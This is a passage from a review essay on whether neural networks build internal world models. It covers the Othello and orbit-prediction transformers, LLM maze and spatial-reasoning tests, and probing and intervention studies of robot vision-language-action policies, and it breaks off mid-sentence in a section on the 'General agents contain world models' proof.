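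In Othello, autoencoders have had mixed success even at recovering the familiar board. They found only 9 of 180 board features, according to the title of a 2024 report by Huben and colleagues that Cao and colleagues cite. Later designs do considerably better. Cao and colleagues compared eight of them with roughly similar numbers of active features. They labelled each feature with the facts about the board that it reliably predicted, then tried to rebuild the board from whichever features were active. The scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, where 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

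The designs were not trained under identical conditions, but such a wide range on the same network suggests that the result depends heavily on the tool. Every autoencoder of this kind assumes that the network represents things with features, only a few of which are active at once. That assumption suits a list of passages in a maze, but it may not suit a continuous quantity as well, such as a robot's distance from a wall, which an autoencoder could split into many small pieces. The scoring also relies on the human template again, since a feature gets credit only for matching the board as people describe it.

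Other methods assume less about how the network represents things, but they also reveal less. The compression and distinction tests described earlier need no guess about what the activations mean, but they do need a correct list of the environment's states. They show only whether the network's behaviour is consistent with those states. The step-length detector needs no board, and it can show that something unusual happened but not what it was.

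Researchers could also switch off features one by one, without labelling them first, and record how the network's behaviour changes. That would show which features affect behaviour, even if they correspond to nothing in a human description of the maze or the board. Someone would still have to work out what the affected situations have in common, which may be the hardest step if the network's categories are unfamiliar. A feature that affects many moves but fits no known label could be an artefact of the autoencoder or a part of the map that people have no word for.

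## Whether the training set-up decides which model forms

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For one planet and one star, both descriptions give the same future positions, so a network that predicts those positions well could be using either one, or neither. Since 2025 researchers have disputed which description, if either, one particular network learned. Much of the dispute is about the network's design, especially how it receives positions and how much of the past they cover.

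### Accurate orbits and meaningless forces

Vafa and colleagues trained the network in the study that introduced the inductive-bias probe. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded each system as a sequence of positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, using 20 billion tokens of this data. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

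That figure is less impressive than it looks, because planets barely move between observations. Guessing that a planet stays where it is gives about 99.8 percent less squared error than always guessing the orbit's average position. But the network had clearly learned a lot about orbits. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of the stay-put guess for the next step, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

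To find out whether it had learned Newton's law, the researchers fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of new examples. They gave it the true force on each planet at 1 percent of the positions in our own solar system and had it predict the rest. The predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 other systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. Newton's law is

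F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. The five samples gave five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all. As a control, the researchers used a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar training examples. The search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. Another transformer, trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses, also produced a nonsensical law.

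Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But each sample was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test systems, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If the network applied one law near the star and another far away, every draw would contain much the same mixture of the two. The five unrelated formulas more likely mean that no short formula fits the network's predictions well. The network still failed to learn Newton's law from examples, although the control shows that doing so was possible. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said the question was whether AI has made this leap so far, not whether it ever could.

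### Position as 7,000 unrelated symbols

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reopened the released network to find out why it had failed. They began with how it receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, as if it were a word. The coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun. The token for a coordinate x is

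k = ⌊(x/50 + 1) · 3500⌋

where the brackets mean "round down". A planet at 1.00 AU gets token 3570, and one at 1.02 AU gets token 3571.

A person can see that these numbers are neighbours, but the network can't. It looks up each token in a table of 768 numbers per token, which start out random, so before training, token 3570 is no more similar to 3571 than to 12. The training score depends only on the probability the network gave to the correct token, so the score is the same whether the network puts all its confidence one bin away or thousands of bins away. The network can learn which bins are neighbours only from their tokens appearing in similar orbits.

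Liu and colleagues searched the table for directions that order the tokens by coordinate. The best directions for x and y each had an R² of about 0.86, so the tokens were in roughly the right order overall, but nearby tokens were badly scrambled. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit using these directions, the circle became four blurred clouds, one for each quadrant. The table recorded which quadrant a point was in, but little about its position within the quadrant.

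Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker", since calculating the force requires the distance, which in turn requires a good map. That seems too strong. The 0.86 describes only the network's input table, and later layers can combine the table's numbers in other ways. The network could hardly have predicted orbits so accurately if it had permanently lost the fine positions. Liu and colleagues accept that a map could exist in a form their linear test would miss.

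### Whether more data would fix the map

To see what puts such a table in order, they used a simpler world, a point swinging back and forth along a line. They trained small transformers with different numbers of bins, V, and different numbers of training tokens, D. The results fit

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

The left side measures how far the table falls short of perfect order. Doubling the data (D) cuts this shortfall by more than half, while doubling the number of bins (V) multiplies it by about 2.5. To keep the shortfall constant, D^(1.15) must grow in proportion to V^(1.33), so D must grow as V^(1.16). Doubling the bins takes about 2.2 times as much data for a map of equal quality, and going from 128 bins to 7,000 would take about 100 times as much.

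The formula doesn't attribute the orbit network's shortfall to a lack of data. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it gives a shortfall of less than one millionth, and the actual shortfall was 0.14. But the formula was fitted to at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens of much simpler motion, so there was little reason to expect it to hold at that scale. In larger runs with 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, Liu and colleagues saw the improvement slow markedly. Giving each token 768 numbers instead of 32 didn't help and may have hurt, whereas cutting the number of bins to 128 helped dramatically. Perhaps training does little to tidy a network's table once the later layers can predict well without a tidy one, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

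Using fewer bins makes positions less precise. With 128 bins across 100 AU, the Earth's whole orbit would be less than three bins wide. Coordinates can instead be given to the network as ordinary numbers, which are already in order. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues found that this was probably because small errors build up when a network feeds its own predictions back in as inputs. The predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Tokens limit this problem because every prediction has to land in one of a fixed set of bins.

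The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, ordinary numbers did better than tokens at every data size tested. Without noise, tokens could do better with a lot of data, which fits the earlier finding.

Scale can also mean using a large general-purpose model that has read plenty of physics. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, the full paths of planets in five solar systems and ten force values for each, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining points were poor. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) describes similar trouble in the later models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had to find the laws of simulated worlds. In one world, particles responded with three different hidden strengths,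 and all ten failed attempts assumed a single strength. In another, which contained dark matter, Opus 4.7 measured a large excess acceleration and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. These examples were picked from failures, so they give little indication of how often the models succeed.

### Two past positions or a hundred

Ordered coordinates were not enough to produce Newton's law. Liu and colleagues' networks could see up to 100 past positions, and Newton's law needs only two. Over a short time step Δt, with the star at the origin,

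r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · GM · r(t) / |r(t)|³

where r is the planet's position, M the star's mass and G the gravitational constant. The first two terms carry the planet on in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the star. A network that sees only the latest two positions can predict well by computing something like that last term. A network with a long history can instead fit an ellipse to all the points and follow it round.

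Liu and colleagues trained networks with different windows, the number of past positions a network can see, and probed them for both kinds of quantity. For Newton, they looked for the force and its two components. For Kepler, they looked for the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. These are the approximate scores of the best linear probes:

| Past positions the network sees | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) |
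|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The balance shifted gradually for windows in between. The networks with long windows also predicted better many steps ahead. Liu and colleagues think this is because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. It would be wrong to assume that the network with the best long-range forecasts computes forces.

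Every star had the same mass in this experiment, so the latest two positions were enough to calculate both the force and the ellipse. Both networks therefore had the information for either description, and the probes show only which quantities were easiest to read from each network. Even a score of 0.9 is fairly high. Nobody edited the force inside the two-position network to see whether the planet's predicted path changed, so the evidence that this network uses the force is weaker than the evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board.

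The two-position result also depends on the simplified data. In the original study, stars ranged from half to five times the sun's mass. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but it takes at least a third to show how strongly its star pulls on it. On the original data, a model limited to two positions would probably predict poorly rather than learn Newton's law.

Two other studies suggest that longer windows don't always help. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) reports that longer windows reduced errors on familiar kinds of system, but errors on unfamiliar kinds soon stopped falling. In *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026), a transformer reproduced the repeating cycles of one simple system in 74 percent of cases when it used four past states and in 25 percent when it used 255. However, 255 states was far longer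 than the training sequences, and that version also failed on familiar cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of window length.

A network that uses an ellipse to describe a planet's path is correct, even though Liu and colleagues treat only the force-based network as having found the mechanism behind the orbits. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) allows for this view in its example of a device that predicts where Mars will appear in the sky. If the device first works out an elliptical orbit and derives the angle from that, it has an underlying spatial model and is doing more than fitting a curve to past angles.

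### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the forces

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the original kind of network did represent forces, and that fine-tuning damaged the representation. They repeated the orbit experiment with a network of the same size, but left it unchanged and trained only a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 test sets outside the training distribution, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict force, the correlation of its predictions was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so a good part of the first probe's success came from the network's processing.

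The linear probe did best at the tenth of the network's 12 layers. In early layers, a small nonlinear probe could read the force better than a linear one. We would expect both results if the network starts with badly ordered coordinates and sorts them out in later layers. They suggest that the scrambled table was less of an obstacle than Liu and colleagues thought.

Internò and colleagues also found that, among the units fine-tuning changed most, the strongest correlation with the planet's speed or its distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed about the same. They call this erasure, though a drop of 0.15 seems more like weakening. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. The uniform mass could explain the poor results for our own solar system, which has only one star, but not the five strange formulas, which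 Vafa and colleagues took from systems with a wide range of star masses.

The evidence that the unchanged network contains Newton's law is also patchy. The probe's correlation was only about 0.4 for Venus, and its typical error for Uranus was about 70 percent. When Internò and colleagues ran a formula search on the probe's readings, the best result combined 0.1/r² with a leftover sine term. A simpler candidate was

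F ≈ 1 / (1/r + 1.16)

which has the force growing with distance. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83 percent of the variation, well short of the 0.999 from Liu and colleagues' two-position network.

The two groups partly measure different things. Internò and colleagues show that a probe can read a fair approximation of the force from the network, while Vafa and colleagues show that the network doesn't make good use of it when learning a new task from limited examples. Both findings can be true, just as the language models described earlier could represent a grid of words and still fail to use it. Vafa and colleagues' test is more relevant for predicting what the network will do after fine-tuning. Neither test shows whether the network uses the force when it predicts orbits.

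### Forecasting the model from the design

If Liu and colleagues are right about windows, someone could guess from a network's window length how it predicts orbits, without looking inside it. Suppose a collision knocks a planet onto a new path. A network given two positions should recover as soon as both come from after the collision. A network given 100 would have points from two different ellipses in its window, and its predictions would probably be off until most of the old points had dropped out. Liu and colleagues expect force-based networks to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation and report no test of it.

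Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried other design changes in transformers of nearly the same size, again with 7,000 bins per coordinate but only 100,000 training orbits. In one change, they trained the network to also predict each planet's angular momentum, which depends on the planet's mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant along a true orbit. Other networks predicted how the planet moved relative to its star. Some of these also had a component that calculated distances and relative motion between bodies, or were trained to predict how their own activations would change from one step to the next.

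| Design | Position error (AU²) | Drift in angular momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary positions, angular momentum in training | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative positions, distances between bodies | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Relative positions, predicting activation changes | 0.14 | 0.73 |

Both additions to relative positions made the forecasts more accurate and the angular momentum less steady. The network in the last row was still the best of nine designs at learning the direction of the force from a few examples, but that comparison used only one training run per design. So a ranking by forecast accuracy would differ from a ranking by steadiness or by how well the networks learn forces.

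Other kinds of network can also approximate motion without accurately capturing the physics behind it. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports that a network can approximate the motion of objects while its predicted paths violate conservation of energy. In *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026), a network matched short stretches of motion almost perfectly but estimated the underlying energy function much less accurately, especially where two particles came close together. Short stretches of motion are compatible with many different energy functions.

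Recovering a known law doesn't show which model a network has formed either. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network, trained without physical labels, whose internal frequencies almost exactly match Kepler's relation between an orbit's size and its period. But any network that gets the periods right will reproduce this relation, whether it uses ellipses, forces or something else.

Forecasts based on design also have to allow for chance. Christou and colleagues trained each design in the table three times from different random starting points. For the ordinary-positions design, the standard deviation of the error was 1.64, larger than the average error of 1.08. Adding angular momentum to the training improved the forecast in every matched pair of runs, including when they extended the comparison to five pairs. But when they replaced angular momentum with a similar quantity that isn't constant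 along an orbit, the angular-momentum version did better in only three of the five pairs.

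## Whether findings from toy domains hold for large language models and for machines that move

Most of the networks discussed so far learned a single game, maze or city, and researchers could check them against a complete list of the facts. Large language models learn from text on almost every subject, so any map they have must come from a mixture of descriptions, code and coordinates. Robots learn from camera images and movements, which ought to be a better source of spatial knowledge than text. Either kind of training could produce a more coherent map than the small networks had, or a less coherent one.

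### The same maze in two formats

A system with a map of a maze should be able to use it however the maze was described. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models from 2025. The models had to find the shortest path between opposite corners of 50 mazes at each size from five-by-five to nine-by-nine. One version of the prompt listed the pairs of connected cells, much like the prompts for the small maze networks described earlier. The other drew the maze in rows of characters, with "#" for a wall and a dot for an open square. The paper calls this second format "visual", although it is also text.

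These are the shares of mazes solved when the prompt told the models to reason step by step before answering:

| Model | 5×5, list | 5×5, drawn | 7×7, list | 7×7, drawn | 9×9, list | 9×9, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

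Three of the four models did far better with the list. Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods specific to one format rather than on an abstract understanding of the maze.

The scores for drawn mazes are suspiciously similar, though. On the smallest mazes, no model got above 38 percent with any prompt or number of worked examples. Models that differed so much on the lists would be unlikely to score so similarly by chance, so something in the format or the scoring may have held them all back. For example, if a drawing marks whole squares as walls, its squares may be numbered differently from those in a list of connections, and a model could find a good path but write it in the wrong coordinates. The mazes also contained loops, but an answer counted only if it exactly matched one stored path, so an equally short alternative could be marked wrong. That rule applied to both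 formats, so it can't explain the whole gap between them.

Performance also depended on whether the prompt told the models to reason first. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of the smallest listed mazes without that instruction and 78 percent with it. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model couldn't solve mazes.

In another test, the models answered four questions in a row comparing distances in a maze, and the last question repeated the first. Gemini typically searched the maze again from the beginning. The researchers treat this as a sign that models don't build up knowledge of a maze, but a model that has a map could also search again. Claude often referred back to its earlier analysis and reused its distances.

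In an easier task, the difference between formats shrank in larger models. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, had Llama 3 models move one step at a time towards a goal on an empty five-by-five grid. The prompts gave positions as coordinates, as a drawn grid or in sentences, with two variants of each. The model with 8 billion parameters reached the goal in 66 percent of trials with its best coordinate format and in at most 30 percent with a drawing or sentences. The two largest models, with 70 and 90 billion parameters, reached it in more than 74 percent of trials in every format. Coordinates may have been the easiest format because, with no walls, the model only has to compare two pairs of numbers.

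Martorell also looked inside the 8-billion-parameter model. Linear probes could read the positions of the agent and the goal within each format, but a probe trained on one format did much worse on another, especially if the two formats were of different types. Still, some individual units tracked the agent's row or column in all six formats. This is consistent with the model having some spatial information that is shared across formats and a good deal that depends on the format. These results are correlational, so they don't show that the model used those units to choose its moves.

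Newer models have replaced all the models tested in both studies, so the scores are not a guide to which mazes a current model can solve. The comparison between formats is still useful, because a model can improve at mazes without getting better at recognising the same maze in a different format.

### Household scenes in eight languages

Translation is another way to change a description without changing the space. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) described 100 simulated houses in eight languages and in a structured format, then asked 13 models about the scenes. The models included GPT-4o from 2024, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash, and open models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters.

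The easiest questions asked for simple facts about objects. Harder ones required the model to combine several facts, take a different viewpoint, follow changes to the scene or write out the whole scene as a graph. Some viewpoint questions required converting a direction on the floor plan into the direction for someone in the room, or the reverse. Except where a model could barely answer the simple questions, every model scored less than half as well on viewpoint questions as on simple facts in every language. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered about 89 percent of the simple questions correctly and roughly a quarter of the viewpoint questions.

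This resembles the difficulty with other viewpoints in vision-language models mentioned earlier, but people had trouble with viewpoint in this test too. Pan and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who also had only the text and couldn't take notes. They scored 0 percent on viewpoint in all eight languages, compared with 41 percent on changes to the scene.

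The paper attributes this to the limits of working memory. A score of exactly zero in every language also suggests another problem, perhaps with the questions or the scoring. Skipped questions counted as wrong, and some viewpoint questions in the full test are yes-or-no questions that anyone could guess. Whatever the reason, the test gives no evidence that the models are worse than people at changing viewpoint from a written description.

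The graph task comes closer to measuring how a model represents space. The models had to list the objects in a scene and state which contained which. On a scale that penalises both omissions and inventions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 87 for the objects in English but only 53 for the relations between them. All 13 models did better on objects than on relations, but the size of the gap varied, which suggests it is not a fixed limit of language models. GPT-4o scored 97 for objects and 88 for relations, and Qwen3.5-Flash scored above 98 on both.

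Scores on the harder levels also varied by language. For nine of the models, the average over all levels was about 25 points lower in Arabic than in English, and about 20 points lower in Thai. These gaps could mean that the models build different maps from the same description in different languages, but poor Arabic would also lower the score of a model that was good at building maps. Telling models to reason step by step raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's viewpoint score from 10 to 43 percent but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 points.

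### Spatial information in the middle layers

The household tests all measure behaviour. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for spatial information inside Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, two small open models from 2024. It used three kinds of puzzle in English, Chinese and Arabic. In the first, the model had to work out how the first and last objects were related from a chain of relations such as "A is left of B". In the second, it had to give the final heading after a series of turns. In the third, it had to give the final coordinates after a list of moves, rotations and reflections from a given starting point.

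For the chains of relations, each relation corresponds to one step along an axis. If v(r) is the step for relation r, the position of each new object is

p(new) = p(reference) + v(r)

and the answer depends on the difference between the last position and the first. The researchers trained linear probes to read this difference from the activations. They did the same for the heading and the final coordinates in the other puzzles. The models had to choose an answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

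The version of Qwen trained to follow instructions got 49 percent of the relation puzzles right in English, 28 percent of the headings and 62 percent of the coordinates. The best probe had an R² of 0.37 for relations. For coordinates, the paper's table gives 0.40, but its text gives about 0.25. The probe could not recover headings from any layer. The spatial information that the probes did find was clearest in the middle layers and declined sharply before the output.

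An and colleagues interpret the fading as a failure to carry spatial information through to the answer. But the last layers only need to represent which option to choose, so even a perfect solver could discard the coordinates after using them. The researchers' interventions show that at least some of the spatial information was in use before it faded. When they replaced middle-layer activations in the coordinate puzzles with activations for a different position, the answers shifted towards that position. The same change in the final layers had little effect. Turning off the most important spatial features lowered accuracy on these puzzles by 14.5 percent, while turning off unrelated features made almost no difference.

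Llama 3 8B illustrates how poorly probe scores predict performance. Its R² for coordinates in English was 0.39, about the same as Qwen's, but it answered only 2 percent of those puzzles correctly. That is far worse than guessing, so the model may simply have failed to answer in the required form.

The three kinds of puzzle shared only 12 to 18 percent of their spatial features. This could mean that the models lack a unified map, as the paper argues. But heading and position are different quantities, and mammals also track them with different cells. A stronger test would use one space for all three tasks and check whether changing a wall or a position affected every answer that depended on it.

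### A rough layout before drawing

Models trained only on text and code can write programs that draw recognisable pictures. Doing this well requires a layout, and *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) tested whether any of that layout exists in the model before it writes the first line of code. Eight open models with 8 to 34 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and others of a similar age, wrote short programs that drew on a 24-by-24 grid.

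When the prompt specified the position, size and colour of every shape, at least half of each model's drawings were perfect. The models differed much more when the prompt only named a subject and left the arrangement open, so writing the code was not the main obstacle. But all eight models did better when they wrote SVG, a common web graphics format that they had probably seen in training, with scores rising by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 5.

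The researchers divided the canvas into 36 blocks and had each model draw the same subjects repeatedly. The probes used the activations from just before the model began to write to predict how often it would draw in each block. Their R² was on average 0.16 higher than that of a baseline that used only the words of the prompt, and they outperformed the baseline in all eight models.

A prompt like "a house on a hill" already implies a rough arrangement, so the researchers divided each layout into two parts for the two models they examined most closely:

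own layout = average of the other seven models + what is particular to this model

The probes explained 55 percent of the variation in the shared part for one model and 57 percent for the other, while the words alone explained 29 percent. The probes explained almost none of the particular part, although the models' drawings were consistent enough that a perfect probe could have explained roughly 90 percent of it. The activations evidently contained a typical layout for the subject, but the probes found nothing in them about where a given model would depart from that layout. There were only 145 prompts and the probes were linear, so they may have missed details represented in a more complicated way.

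The researchers then stopped each program after its first shape, added the model's own next shape and let the model continue. In one version, they moved the added shape to a spot that was empty in the original drawing. GLM-4 32B drew further shapes in 85 percent of cases with the shape moved and 44 percent without the move. For Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 41 and 3 percent. The models apparently track what the code has drawn so far, much as Othello-GPT tracks a board from a list of moves. But the researchers edited the code rather than the activations, so they haven't shown that the models use the layout the probes detected.

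### Robots with moved cameras and objects

Many robots now run on *vision-language-action policies*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test these policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a tin of soup and putting it in a basket. Success rates above 90 percent are common, but the test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for changes in the objects' starting positions that are often too small to notice.

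Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the scenes more noticeably and tested ten policies. The full test has 10,030 variants, and *DIVA* (2026), which uses it for a newer policy, explains that policies may train only on the standard demonstrations. Some variants change the lighting, the background or the wording of the instruction. Others move the external camera, start the arm in a different pose, or add objects and move the target. The table gives success rates for six of the original policies:

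| Policy | Original scenes | Camera moved | Arm in a new pose | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77% | 1% | 4% | 32% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 60% | 37% | 77% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95% | 17% | 44% | 72% |
| π0 | 94% | 16% | 7% | 70% |
| π0-fast | 86% | 66% | 25% | 70% |
| UniVLA | 95% | 4% | 50% | 34% |

Most of these policies did not cope with a different camera angle, though a policy that first computed where things were in the room and then how to reach them should have. OpenVLA-OFT did much better with a camera on its wrist, but the researchers moved only the external camera, so the wrist view still resembled its training data. When they blacked out the external camera, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of trials. The wrist camera shows objects relative to the hand, which may let a policy finish a grasp without much information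 about the rest of the room.

The last column combines two changes: adding extra objects and moving the target. For several policies, including π0, extra objects made little difference, but moving the target caused a large drop. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined moved objects more closely. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once an object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4 units. Even after small shifts, the policies tended to reach for the old position. In one example, the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the arm closed its gripper where the bottle had been.

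These are errors about the world as well as differences from people, because the arm reaches where the bottle isn't. Someone who had repeatedly seen the arm succeed in the usual scene would expect it to reach for the bottle in its new position. The tests don't show which step fails. The policy might never represent the new position, or it might represent it and still make the old movement.

OpenVLA-OFT seems to use the instruction when it can't infer the task from the picture, so the two studies' claim that the policies mostly ignore instructions looks too strong. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction on one group of tasks. In a later paper, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), the same policy succeeded without an instruction 96 percent of the time on tasks where the objects in view made the goal obvious, but only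 12 percent of the time on another group where the goal was less obvious.

### What researchers find inside robot policies

OpenVLA succeeded in 1 percent of the trials with a moved camera. Yet Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* that the same policy has an internal world model. They converted successive states of the environment into lists of numbers and subtracted each from the next. Probes on the policy's activations predicted these differences better than baseline methods did. A policy that controls an arm would need some information about how the scene is changing, but the probe results don't show whether OpenVLA uses that information, or whether it could do so from a new camera angle.

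Grant and colleagues intervened directly. They recorded a policy's activations while it carried out task A, then had it start task B in a different scene. At every moment of task B, they replaced some of its activations H with those recorded at the same moment of task A:

Hₜ(B) ← Hₜ(A)

The policy still received the images and instruction for task B. To find out which task it followed, the researchers compared its movement with the usual movements for A and B:

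Δₜ = cos(aₜ, aₜ(A)) − cos(aₜ, aₜ(B))

Here aₜ is the policy's movement and cos measures how closely two movements agree. If Δ is positive, the movement is more like task A.

π0.5 followed task A's path in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes. It moved to where the objects had been in task A, regardless of the scene in front of it. The researchers conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates in its workspace, and that this explains why it fails when objects move.

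The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The replaced activations came from near the end of the part of π0.5 that generates movements, and they may contain almost everything that determines where the arm goes next. Any policy has to turn what it sees into specific movements at some point. If researchers replace the activations at that point with recorded ones, the arm will repeat the recorded movement, even if the policy normally works out the object's position afresh each time. The experiment shows that late activations specify a place rather than "wherever the soup is", but not that the policy got that place from memory. The evidence for memory comes mainly from the behavioural tests, where the arm reached for the old position even though nobody had changed any activations.

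The result also varied between policies. The corresponding figures were 57 percent for GR00T N1.5 and 52 percent for SmolVLA, close to an even split between the two tasks. The replacement usually stopped these policies from completing task B, but it didn't reliably make them perform task A.

A similar experiment worked on a real robot arm. Recorded activations made the arm carry out the recorded task instead of the one in its instruction in all 26 trials with one orientation, and in 18 of 26 with another. Without them, or with random changes, it never carried out the recorded task. When the researchers moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. It picked up the wrong block if there was one there and otherwise closed its gripper on empty space. The effect therefore also occurs outside simulation, although the same doubt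 about replaying recorded activations applies.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that, for directional language in GR00T N1.7, the arrangement of activations is a poor guide to which of them affect the robot's movements. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) studied robots that follow written directions through a building. Changing the activations enabled a real robot to recover from navigation failures in unfamiliar surroundings without retraining. This shows that the activations influence where the robot goes, but not that they contain a map of the building.

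### Whether physical training narrows the gap

Training on movement has not been enough to give these policies a reliable map of the space around them, because they can do well in training without one. In the standard LIBERO demonstrations, the camera stays in place and objects barely move from their usual positions, so a policy can link each familiar scene to a familiar movement without learning to separate the bottle's position from the camera's. The navigation agent described earlier, which was trained in a single house, likewise memorised its routes.

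More varied training may help, but the evidence is mixed. Fei and colleagues attribute the greater robustness of π0 and π0-fast to their more diverse training. Yet π0 was among the weakest of the ten policies when the camera moved or the arm started in a new pose. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the newer π0.5 averages 84.6 percent across all the LIBERO-Plus changes, compared with 71.4 percent for OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the original ten. But Zhou and colleagues found that π0.5 never got above 38 percent when they moved the objects in their own test. A policy can evidently have a high average across many kinds of change, most of them unrelated to position, and still do badly when objects are displaced.

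Another possible remedy is to change the coordinates in which a policy expresses its movements. Many policies give commands in a fixed frame for the whole workspace, so the numbers for moving the hand ten centimetres forwards depend on which way it is pointing. In a frame that turns with the hand or the object, the same movement can have the same numbers everywhere. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy, MCF-Proto, that chooses a local frame from what it observes. Its largest gains came when the researchers moved the camera or changed the arm's starting pose.

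The table compares three policies from 2026 with the best result among the original ten policies for each change. Each of those older results came from a different policy.

| Policy | Camera moved | Arm in a new pose | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the original ten (2025) | 66% | 50% | 77% |
| MCF-Proto (May 2026) | 70% | 66% | 82% |
| w²VLA (June 2026) | 10% | not given | 67% |
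| ΔWAM (October 2026) | 61% | 96% | 58% |

The w²VLA policy, from the same paper as π0.5's average, fails almost completely when the camera moves, but it scored highest on noisy images among the policies compared there. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a "world action model", a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The model succeeds in 98 percent of the original scenes and handles a new arm pose very well, but it does less well with new viewpoints and layouts, despite learning to predict the scene. With a moved camera, the best competing policy in that paper reached about 76 percent, 15 points more than ΔWAM.

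ΔWAM learned only from the standard demonstrations, without the large-scale robot training that several competitors had. Its success with new arm poses suggests that a better design can make up for some gaps in the training data. It shows no comparable improvement with moved objects, although those figures mix displaced targets with harmless clutter. The researchers suggest that new viewpoints and large rearrangements require reasoning about the whole scene. Their evidence is behavioural, so it does not show whether ΔWAM lacks a map of the rearranged scene or has one but does not use it to guide its movements.

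## Whether a system's plan can be read from its internal state

An observer who can see a policy's activations may not need to work out its whole map. If the policy stores a plan, the observer can look for the planned route, which would be more useful for forecasting because it covers only where the system is about to go, not everywhere it could go. But a policy may have no plan. The robot arm that closed its gripper on empty space may have been producing one practised movement after another. Whether a policy has a plan depends partly on what the system has to be able to do.

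### What competence guarantees

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must contain a model of its environment if it can reach a wide enough range of goals. A model here means a table that gives, for every state s and action a, the probability P that the next state will be s′.

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its goals are states to reach, either immediately or eventually. Goals can form a chain, so that the agent has to achieve one after another, and they can include alternatives. The *depth* n of a goal is the length of its longest chain. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal up to depth n it must satisfy

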